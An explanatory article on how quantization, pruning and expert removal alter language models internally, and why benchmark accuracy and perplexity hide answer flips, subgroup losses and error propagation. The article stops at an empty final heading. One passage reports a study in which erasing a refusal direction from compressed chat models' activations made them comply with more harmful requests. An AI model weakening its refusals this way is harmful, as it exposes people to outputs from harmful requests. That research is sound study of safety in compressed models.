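# How Compression Changes a Language Model from the Inside, and Why Benchmarks Cannot Show It

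## What does compression do to a model, and how can one look inside?

Large language models predict text one piece at a time. They consist almost entirely of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are adjusted during training. Compression shrinks a model after training. The two dominant families of methods, according to *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), are quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision, and pruning, which removes weights. Some models also contain many interchangeable subnetworks, called experts, and can be compressed by deleting whole experts. The goal of every method is a smaller model that behaves the same way as the full-precision original.

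People compress models mostly to save memory. A weight normally takes up 16 bits, or two bytes, so the 27-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 needs 54 GB of graphics memory just to hold its weights. At 4 bits per weight it needs 14.1 GB, according to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (Rakka, Fournarakis and colleagues, 2025). That is roughly the difference between needing server hardware and needing a good gaming card. Compression also makes models faster. In the same survey, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, runs at about 136 tokens (word pieces) per second on an Nvidia H100 chip at 16 bits, and at about 212 with 4-bit weights.

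Many people only ever run the compressed version of a model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Among the most popular models, quantized ones rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Three organisations that mostly repackage other developers' models into more efficient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Downloads are only a proxy for use, and these figures leave out whatever companies run on their own servers.

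### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of several thousand numbers in a large model. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes everything after that in terms of the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers contributed.

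Each layer contributes twice, first through attention, the only step that moves information from one token's position to another's. Each of the several heads in an attention block compares the current token's vector with the vectors of the tokens up to that point, turns the comparison scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the tokens' vectors in those proportions after passing them through its own matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies. Compression can therefore make a head draw on the wrong tokens or garble the content it copies from the right ones.

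The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, often called a feed-forward network, comes next and processes each position separately. Its first matrix turns the stream vector into a longer list of numbers, and a simple nonlinear function turns those into the activations of the layer's neurons. More generally, an activation is any number the model computes while it runs, whereas weights stay fixed. Each neuron has a fixed output vector in the layer's second matrix. The layer multiplies each output vector by its neuron's activation, sums the results and adds the sum to the stream.

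Modern models normalize the vector before each of these blocks. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant; the older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so an error that inflates a few entries shrinks all the others.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. Setting aside the final normalization,

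$$\text{logits} = \Big(x_0 + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}\Big)\, W_U$$

where $x_0$ is the starting vector of the last token. Researchers often track a single number from this list, the logit difference: the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one.

To judge a model on ordinary text, they mostly use perplexity. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, average the logarithms, flip the sign and undo the logarithm:

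$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A model that always spread its probability evenly over ten candidates, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better. It is computed from an average over every token in the text, so serious damage to a few predictions can barely change it.

A mixture-of-experts model changes one part of this design. In place of a single MLP, a layer holds many of them (the experts) plus a router, a small matrix that turns the token's stream vector into one score per expert. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores, the "top-k", and adds up their outputs in proportions that depend on the scores:

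$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its share. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts in each layer and runs two of them per token. Each expert is either run or skipped, so a tiny error can swap one expert for another when their scores are nearly equal.

Such models need little compute for their size but a lot of memory. Kimi K2, a Chinese model that Longpre and colleagues cite, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token, but all of them must be in memory because the next token may need any expert. Quantization greatly reduces the memory required. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) lists Mixtral at 96.8 GB in 16-bit form and 19.3 GB with 3 bits per expert weight, while its average score on eight benchmarks falls from 72.72 to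 70.85.

### Rounding the weights

The plainest form of quantization is round-to-nearest. Take a group of weights, find the largest absolute value, and lay an evenly spaced grid from minus that value to plus that value. In the symmetric version that Rakka and colleagues give, with $b$ bits per weight,

$$S = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{\,b-1}-1}, \qquad q = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{S}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = S\,q$$

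$S$ is the step between grid points, $q$ is the small integer that goes into memory, and $\hat{w}$ is the value that the model ends up using. At 4 bits the denominator is 7, so $q$ runs from −7 to 7. (Four bits could encode 16 values; the symmetric grid gives one up to keep zero in the middle.)

Suppose a group has just four weights: 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04. The largest is 0.70, so the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1.

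| Weight | Weight ÷ step | Stored integer | Value used | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

No error can exceed half a step, which is 0.05 here. Relative to their size, though, small weights have much larger errors than large ones, and the last weight has been rounded to zero. The step depends only on the largest weight in the group, so an outlier of 7.0 would widen it to 1.0 and round the three smaller weights to zero. For that reason, practitioners usually give each short run of weights, often 128 of them, its own step.

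How much this rounding matters depends on the inputs the weights multiply. If these four weights belong to one neuron and all four inputs equal 1, the original output is 0.55 and the rounded one is 0.50, which is probably harmless. If the fourth input is 10, the original output is 0.91 and the rounded one is still 0.50. Rounding has removed almost half the output because it set the weight that looked most negligible to zero.

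Better methods use this fact by running sample text, called calibration data, through the model to see what inputs each layer gets. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights in turn and after each step adjusts the ones it has not yet rounded, so that the layer's output on the calibration data changes as little as possible. AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) finds the weights that receive large inputs, multiplies them by a factor before rounding, and divides the matching inputs by the same factor.

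In the example, AWQ with a factor of 2 doubles the weight from 0.04 to 0.08, which rounds to 0.1, and halves the input from 10 to 5. The output becomes 1.00, which is off by 0.09, compared with 0.41 for plain rounding, and memory use is practically the same. The gain on real models can be just as large. When Lin and colleagues quantized OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, to 3 bits, its perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54 with plain rounding but only to 11.39 with AWQ. They also argue that GPTQ may fit the calibration text too closely and do worse on other kinds of text. Their own method competes with GPTQ, but the concern is reasonable for any method that adjusts weights to suit a small sample.

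GPTQ and AWQ round only the weights and leave activations at 16 bits. Other schemes round both, typically to 8 bits, so the errors depend on the prompt as well as the model.

### Deleting weights, heads and experts

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and the fraction set to zero is called the sparsity. Magnitude pruning, the oldest method still in common use, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Like plain rounding, it fails to account for the inputs.

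Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a small change that helps a lot. Their method, Wanda, scores the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

or the size of the weight times the norm of its input, meaning the square root of the summed squares of that input over all the calibration tokens. Within the set of weights that feed each output, Wanda removes those with the lowest scores. It does not retrain the model or adjust the survivors.

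If the fourth input in the earlier four-weight example is ten times as large as the others, magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity keeps 0.70 and −0.31, and the output drops from 0.91 to 0.39. Wanda's scores are proportional to 0.70, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.40, so it keeps the first and last weights. Its output is 1.10, which is also wrong but much closer to 0.91.

Real models behave similarly. Removing half of LLaMA-7B's weights lowered its average accuracy over seven tasks from 59.99% to 46.94% with magnitude pruning and to 54.21% with Wanda. Larger models lost less accuracy. LLaMA-65B went from 66.97% to 66.67% with Wanda. Sun and colleagues used only 128 sequences of web text for calibration.

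Scattered zeros leave the weight matrix the same size, and ordinary hardware multiplies by zero as slowly as by any other number. One compromise is a regular pattern, such as at most two nonzero weights in every four, which some Nvidia chips can exploit. The stricter pattern leaves less choice about what to remove, and Wanda's accuracy on LLaMA-7B drops further, to 48.53%. Structured pruning deletes entire neurons, attention heads or layers. This makes the matrices smaller, which helps on any hardware, but every deletion removes useful weights along with useless ones.

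Expert removal is structured pruning on the largest scale. A typical method ranks the experts in each layer by how often the router picks them on calibration data, or by how much they add to the output. It then deletes the lowest-ranked experts and their entries in the router, which divides the same tokens among those that remain. Which experts survive depends heavily on the calibration data, because an expert that specialises in Portuguese or tax law will look idle if the data contains neither.

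### Tools for looking inside

A model can reach a right answer for the wrong reason. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that pruning removes the components that normally produce a behaviour while redundant computation elsewhere compensates. Detecting this requires examining the model's activations as well as its answers, and the field that does so is called mechanistic interpretability. Some of its tools only describe what happens inside a model, while others test causes by intervening.

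The logit lens is the simplest descriptive method. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the final normalization and the unembedding, as if the model ended there. The intuition, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that a transformer refines its prediction gradually from layer to layer. Applying the lens to an original and a compressed model on the same prompt shows roughly at what depth their predictions start to differ. It can mislead, because a middle layer may not encode information in the form that the unembedding expects. The tuned lens, which *MicroLens* (2026) describes as a learned map for each layer, tries to correct for that.

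Direct logit attribution uses the fact that the logits are a sum of contributions from the model's components. Multiplying the output of one head or MLP layer by a token's unembedding column gives that component's direct contribution to the token's logit. Subtracting its contribution to a wrong answer's logit from its contribution to the right answer's gives its share of the logit difference. Ferrando and colleagues also give the formulas for individual neurons. The method counts only direct contributions, so a head that affects the output solely by supplying information to a later head scores about zero, even if it is essential.

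Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem. On the usual view, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons hard to interpret one by one. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a much longer list of numbers $a$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list. Its training minimises

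$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

in which the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of $a$ goes with a direction in activation space, and when that direction stands for a recognisable concept, such as food, researchers speak of a feature. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the original vector, according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. They also warn that small reconstruction errors can accumulate until the rebuilt activations no longer behave like the real ones. On its own an SAE shows that a feature is active. Whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter, and settling that takes an intervention on the feature.

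Ablation is the crudest intervention. It replaces a component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its output on an unrelated input, and measures how the answer changes. Pruning a head is in effect a permanent zero ablation. Zero is also the riskiest replacement to use in an experiment, because later layers may never receive such a state in normal use, and the measured damage then comes partly from the unfamiliar state. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later components sometimes change their behaviour and make up for the loss (self-repair).

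Activation patching is more precise. It copies an internal state from one run into another and lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with a single MLP output, which flips the answer from "Italy" to "France" when copied from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another. To study compression, one can copy the original model's residual stream at layer 10 into the compressed model, at every token position, and see whether the right answer returns. If it does, the decisive damage happened before that point, and the compressed layers after it still work well enough to produce the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the damaged state alone is enough to make the original model fail. Patching between models requires residual streams of the same width, which rounding and the removal of single weights or heads preserve.

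With enough ablation and patching, researchers can sometimes isolate a circuit, a set of heads and neurons that together carry out a particular task. The best-known circuit completes sentences that mention two people and should end with the name of the one who receives something. Circuits are useful for studying compression because researchers know in advance which parts should be working.

Zhang and colleagues rate the logit lens as correlational evidence that takes little compute. They rate ablation and patching as strong causal evidence that takes a lot of compute, because each intervention needs its own pass through the model. People therefore tend to shortlist candidates with the lighter tools and intervene only on those. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked in this order on compressed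 versions of two Llama chat models. They first took the difference between the average residual stream on harmful requests and on harmless ones, a purely descriptive step. Then they erased that direction from the activations, and the compressed models complied with more of the harmful requests.

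## What do benchmark scores leave unexplained?

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly, and so does its 4-bit copy. Most people would conclude that quantization did no harm. But a comparison of the two sets of answers, question by question, might look like this:

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
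| Original wrong | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

In this example 120 answers, or 12%, switched between right and wrong, and accuracy did not move. The general relation, which Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) give in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, is

$$\text{score}_{\text{compressed}} = \text{score}_{\text{original}} + \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $V$ is the number of answers that switched, and $f$ is the fraction of those switches that were improvements. Here $V$ is 120 and $f$ is one half, so the second term is zero. It would also be zero if no answer had switched at all.

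Even the full table would not show the cause. Rounding may have added small errors everywhere, which changed the answers to questions where the original model's top choices were nearly tied. Or it may have badly damaged a few attention heads that some questions depend on, while answers to other questions improved by chance. Later components can also hide most of the damage by compensating for it, which is called self-repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) deliberately rounded ten heads of a small research model badly. The heads' direct contribution to the right answer fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's final logit difference fell by only 0.54.

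Two scores of 80% can fit several explanations equally well, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. This matters in practice because each explanation leads to a different forecast and a different repair. If small errors are spread evenly through the model, results on other tasks should get worse mainly where the model was already unsure, and the obvious remedy is to use more bits throughout. If a few attention heads are broken, the model may fail badly on any task that relies on them, and keeping just those heads at 16 bits might fix it.

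*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found that pruning and quantization both reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on reasoning tasks. Replacing the usual web text in the calibration data with maths and science questions raised the pruned model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 36.9% to 55%, but did not significantly improve the quantized models' scores. The pruning method had evidently been deleting weights that maths needs, because web text made them look unimportant. The quantized models had lost accuracy for some other reason, which could not be inferred from the drop in their scores.

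### Answers that flip

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call switches like those in the table "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They tested six quantization schemes on seven tasks, mostly with chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one scheme, GPTQ at 8 bits, left nearly all answers unchanged.

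Harder tasks had more flips. Quantizing models to 4 bits with bitsandbytes, a popular library, flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. On GSM8K, the library's 8-bit and 4-bit versions flipped 12–30%. These counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would add roughly 40% to the MMLU figures. Pruning also caused flips. As Dutta and colleagues dropped more of the last layers of Llama 2 13B, or removed more weights with Wanda, flips rose steadily while MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

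The right answers a model gains and loses under compression nearly cancel, which seems odd because a random disturbance should do more harm than good. A decent model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a wrong answer that changes can easily become another wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues attribute the near balance to the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, this gap averaged 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so the same amount of noise changes a larger share of the wrong answers. With 4-bit bitsandbytes quantization, the model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

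Say it starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It then loses 30 of them. It also changes 53 of its 400 wrong answers, and if a third of those land on the right option, it gains about 18. The score drops by only 1.2 points although 48 answers flipped. (Dutta and colleagues found that slightly more than a third land on the right option, which narrows the gap further. The perfect 60–60 split in the first table is tidier than most real cases.)

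On this account, answers can flip without any part of the model having broken, because generic noise near the decision boundary is enough. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports consistent evidence from Proskurina and colleagues, who found that 4-bit GPTQ reduced the model's confidence in the true answer most on items where the original was already unsure.

Perplexity can hide changes through the same kind of cancellation. In the plots that Dutta and colleagues made, the log-probability of each token in the quantized model looked like the original's plus symmetric noise. Such noise averages out to about zero however large it is, so perplexity hardly moves. (Features inside the model can also suffer while perplexity holds steady.)

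It is harder to establish whether users would notice any of this. Dutta and colleagues ran the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and had GPT-4 grade the replies out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 at full precision and between 6.80 and 7.23 after quantization, but Llama 2 13B rose from 6.52 to 6.86 under one 8-bit scheme. They attribute the rise to noisy grading, and noise of that size could also explain a good part of the 70B model's losses. They also give examples of visibly worse replies, such as a 4-bit model that did not begin a story with the required sentence, but they concede that their reading was subjective and call flips "only a warning".

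In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from random variation between training runs. Removing half the weights lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, from 76.68% to 75.87%. But accuracy on 170 of the 1,000 classes, such as particular animals or household objects, changed significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy to 72.60% and raised the number of such classes to 637. Some of these are false alarms, but both counts are far above the roughly 50 expected by chance from 1,000 tests at the 5% level, and the 58 that resulted from just storing the weights at 16 bits.

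Hooker and colleagues also examined the images on which pruned and unpruned networks typically disagreed, about 10% of the test set at 90% sparsity. The unpruned networks had classified only about 40% of a sample of these images correctly. When 85 people inspected a sample, they judged that 59% of these images showed several objects, compared with 40% of other images, and that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9%. A fair number of the changed answers were therefore to questions with no single good answer, which makes a raw count of changes look less alarming, at least for images.

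### Losses that an average hides

A model can lose a lot in one area and almost nothing in the areas that people usually test. Von Rad and colleagues compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Besides quantization and pruning they included distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original. They expressed each result as a percentage of the original model's score. Four of the Llama versions came out as follows:

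| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.78 | 87.41 | 98.03 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.92 | 81.20 | 84.42 |
| Wanda, half the weights removed | 83.66 | 40.15 | 100.67 |
| SparseGPT (another pruning method), half removed | 85.54 | 47.50 | 100.93 |

The AWQ and GPTQ versions score about the same on knowledge but differ by almost 14 points on safety, a score that combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless requests. The pruned versions lost more than half of their reasoning score but none of their safety score. Other studies of compression and refusal have conflicting results, so the ranking of methods here may not carry over to other models.

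Across 17 combinations of method and model, retained performance correlated strongly with retained truthfulness, robustness and ethics (0.73 to 0.90). The correlation was −0.04 for safety, +0.36 for fairness and +0.33 for privacy. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that performance does not predict these three. The data support that conclusion for safety, but 17 points are too few to support it for fairness and privacy. With a sample that small, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

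They also suggest that knowledge survives compression so well because developers have long judged their methods by knowledge tests, and so have optimised for them. The success of maths questions as calibration data for pruning fits that idea.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) examined the results behind the averages for three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and 11 compression methods. One of the tests was PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects of varying fame. Mild compression, such as 4-bit GPTQ or the removal of 5% of the layers, turned 22–35% of the original model's correct answers into wrong ones. PopQA is hard, and the original Llama model got only 26% right, so many of its correct answers were probably fragile.

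Wu and colleagues' most surprising result is that compression reduced accuracy proportionally more on famous facts than on obscure ones. Hooker and colleagues had found the opposite with images, where pruning reduced performance most on unusual examples. But Wu and colleagues divide the compressed model's accuracy by the original's, so their measure also counts correct answers to questions the original got wrong. A few lucky guesses raise it most for obscure facts, where the original had few right answers. The scores also don't show whether the model lost a fact or still stores it but can no longer retrieve it.

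Under mild to moderate compression, models also remained fairly confident in the answers that had become wrong. Their median confidence in these answers was usually between 0.4 and 0.6, even after Wu and colleagues had rescaled the confidence values against actual accuracy. Calibration error, the standard measure of such problems, is the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. It often fell with compression, but it fell most in models that had collapsed, whose confidence and accuracy were both close to zero.

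Changes in bias can cancel out in an overall score, just as flips do. On WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, 3-bit quantization with a method named OmniQuant increased the Llama model's stereotyped choices by about 6 points on the male examples and reduced them by about 4 on the female ones, so the overall score barely moved. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) had already recommended testing each protected group and dialect separately for this reason. But anyone who searches dozens of small groups for the biggest change will find a dramatic one. The largest single shift for Llama was a fall of 53.1 points for the word "secretary" under SparseGPT, with a wide 95% interval from 14.1 to 77.7.

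Two other studies from 2026 compared explanations as well as answers. Both used LIME, a method that hides parts of an input at random to find which ones affect the output most. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) applied it to five image classifiers that told pizza from steak and bikes from bicycles. After 8-bit quantization, one network's LIME maps had a correlation of 0.987 with the original's. For another network, EfficientNet-B0, the correlation was only 0.228, although its accuracy remained competitive. Grad-CAM, which derives its maps from a network's last convolutional layer, gave 0.670 for EfficientNet-B0. The measured change in a network's "reasons" therefore depends a good deal on the tool, and neither tool identifies which weights were responsible.

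Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models and tested them on eight datasets. Removing eight layers usually lowered accuracy by less than 0.06. To test whether LIME's explanations still fitted the model, they deleted the words LIME ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence dropped. A large drop means the model relied on those words. For Llama 2 on a set of yes/no questions, removing eight layers lowered accuracy from 0.777 to 0.765, but the average drop in confidence shrank from 0.282 to 0.112.

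On another dataset, the same model's score moved in the opposite direction, from 0.092 to 0.179. Across the study's comparisons, explanations became less faithful in every case for three models but in only half the cases for Llama 3. The measure also depends on confidence, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model that has become less confident can score lower while relying on the same words. The study does show that steady accuracy can mean very little. Llama 2 was already guessing on a two-way sentiment test before pruning, so it had no accuracy above chance to lose. It scored 0.494 before pruning and 0.491 after losing 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 layers.

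### The case for better tests

A skeptic of internal explanations can fairly point out that researchers found nearly all of this through behavioural tests alone. Counting flips takes only the saved answers from a benchmark run that people do anyway, and calculating subgroup scores takes only labels. Researchers even found the repair for pruned models by changing the calibration data and testing again. Perhaps we only need better benchmarks.

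Divergence measures strengthen this reply considerably. They compare the whole probability distribution over the next token, $p$ for the original and $q$ for the compressed model, on the same text. The two most useful are total variation and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v)-q(v)|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

If the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the compressed model gives them 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09, total variation is 0.06 and KL is about 0.007. The distributions are close, but the most probable token has changed from the first to the second.

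*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured the average total variation and the share of positions at which the most likely token changed, using 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The two were almost equal, with a median ratio of 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.05 means that the most likely token has changed at roughly one position in twenty. This held for nine kinds of disturbance, including rounding, pruning, layer removal and random noise.

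KL requires more careful interpretation because, for a small disturbance, it grows with the square of the change in the logits, while the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion. Cutting KL to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens. The relationship between KL and the number of changed tokens also varies with the model and the text. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed copies across different models and texts, KL ranked 10.8% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1.3% for total variation. On one model and one text, KL ranked nearly all pairs correctly.

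These measures are also related to accuracy. In Dutta and colleagues' data, KL and answer flips had a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every tested model kept its baseline accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01, and that beyond this point accuracy fell roughly linearly as KL rose. A very low divergence is good evidence that a compressed model behaves like the original, and measuring it takes a single pass over some text.

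### What better tests leave open

Most compressed models in use are not that close to the original, and for them the size of the change poorly predicts the loss in performance. Nikolić and colleagues examined 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. Over the full range, higher KL was associated with lower benchmark scores, with correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the versions closest to the original, the ones people would choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. Thirteen other variants of the measurement did no better. KL still correlated with the number of switched answers, $V$ in the formula above, but had little relation to $f$, the share of switches that were improvements.

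The lack of a significant correlation among the "closest" models is partly unavoidable. Models that all score within about 1% of the original differ so little that chance decides much of their ranking. The cutoff for "closest" is also circular, because it was chosen to make the correlation inside it non-significant, although a second cutoff based only on scores gave similar results. But a test on individual coding problems also found that lower KL did not predict success. When exactly one of two quantized versions solved a problem, it was the version with the lower KL on that problem only 42–49% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

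A result on Gemma-3-4B is harder to attribute to chance. Felicio matched two pruned copies on GSM8K so that both had a KL divergence of 0.10 from the original and changed nearly the same share of tokens. The copy made by magnitude pruning lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one made by Wanda gained 4.8. The gap came from which tokens changed or how those changes affected the rest of the solution, which neither KL divergence nor the flip rate measures.

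Total variation is convenient because it relates to changed tokens so regularly, but this also makes it useless for diagnosis. If rounding, pruning and random noise all produce the same relation between divergence and changed tokens, nobody can work out from those two numbers what happened inside the model. More detailed tests narrow the possibilities. For instance, a model that fails only at arithmetic has probably not suffered uniform noise. But these tests still don't show, for example, whether the model has lost a fact or can no longer retrieve it, or which weights to restore.

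Tests also cover only what their designers thought to include. Wu and colleagues found the opposing gender shifts because WinoBias has labels for gender. They would have missed a shift related to an attribute that no dataset labels, and nobody can test a model on every task its users will give it. Knowing the cause might help predict such failures, but only if internal measurements predict them better than a few more tests would, and that needs separate evidence.

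## How does rounding error become a wrong answer?

Rounding turns a weight matrix $W$ into $W + E$, where $E$ contains the rounding errors. Given an input $x$, the matrix now produces $Wx + Ex$ instead of $Wx$, and the unwanted part $Ex$ enters the residual stream along with everything else. Later layers therefore receive slightly wrong inputs, $x + \delta$, and multiply them by weights that have errors of their own:

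$$(W+E)(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta + Ex + E\delta$$

$Wx$ is the output of the original model. $W\delta$ is the inherited error after this matrix has transformed it, and $Ex$ is the new error. $E\delta$ is usually small because it is the product of two errors.

A whole layer also contains attention and nonlinear functions, so its errors don't separate this neatly on paper, but an experiment can separate them. Running the original layer on the damaged input gives the inherited part, and running the quantized layer on the clean input gives the new part. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, did this for five Qwen3 models that they had quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ. The error closely followed a simple rule:

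$$R_{l+1} \approx G_l R_l + Q_l$$

$R_l$ is the squared size of the error entering layer $l$, divided by the squared size of the original state. $Q_l$ is the new error on the same scale. The gain $G_l$ is above 1 if the layer amplifies the incoming error and below 1 if the layer shrinks it.

Small differences in gain compound across layers. Suppose each of 32 layers adds a new error of 0.001. With a gain of 1, $R$ reaches 0.032, so the error is about 18% as large as the state. With a gain of 1.1 the error is about 45% as large, and with a gain of 0.9 about 10%.

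In the Qwen3 models, inherited error made up most of the total at every depth. The smaller models amplified it throughout their middle layers, while the larger ones mostly passed it on unchanged or shrank it slightly. The larger models also tended to add less new error. At 3 bits, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, kept 30.6% of its above-chance score, and the 14-billion-weight model kept 87.9%. At 2 bits, size no longer helped, and none of the five models kept more than 8.4%.

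### Why the error usually stays small

In theory, the error could grow much larger. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a worst-case bound in which every later layer multiplies an early error by more than one. Trained models stay far from this worst case, and the usual explanation, that rounded weights are close to the originals, is incomplete. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded both Qwen3-32B and an untrained copy with random weights to 4 bits. The rounded weights were about equally close to the originals in both, but the untrained network's final error, relative to its state, was 6.7 times as large as the trained model's.

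The difference comes largely from the direction of the errors. If $\Delta h$ is the error in the stream and $\Delta u$ is the error in what a layer adds to it, then

$$\lVert \Delta h_l \rVert^2 = \lVert \Delta h_{l-1} \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta u_l \rVert^2 + 2\,\langle \Delta h_{l-1}, \Delta u_l \rangle$$

If a layer inherits an error of length 3 and adds an error of length 2 at right angles to it, the total error has length 3.6. If the two errors point partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.5, the total has length 2.6, which is less than the inherited error.

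In the trained model, the last term was negative in most layers. Over the first 48 of its 64 layers, it cancelled half of the growth that the added errors would otherwise have caused. This figure excludes about 0.28% of positions, where the cancellation was too weak to contain the error. To test the effect of the cancellation, Chen and colleagues removed the opposing part of the error in layers 17 to 48 while keeping the size of each layer's error unchanged. The final relative error rose 2.94-fold. Nearly all of the cancellation came from how layers responded to errors in their input, and almost none came from errors in their own weights. Nobody has yet explained why training produces this cancellation.

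Some error still reaches the final vector. In Qwen3-32B, 4-bit rounding rotated that vector by about 12.5 degrees on average, but the angle between it and a typical token's column in the unembedding matrix changed by only 0.16 degrees. A token's logit depends on this angle, which changes little because in a space with thousands of dimensions, most of a rotation is at right angles to any particular column. The tokens with the highest scores also had the smallest relative changes.

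If the right answer $a$ leads a wrong answer $b$ by $m$ logits, the remaining error puts $b$ ahead when

$$(w_b - w_a)\cdot \Delta h_{\text{final}} > m$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the two unembedding columns and $\Delta h_{\text{final}}$ is the error after the last normalization. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the most likely token changed at 8–13% of positions, depending on the text, while accuracy on six benchmarks fell by an average of 0.43 points.

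### Two ways to lose a fact

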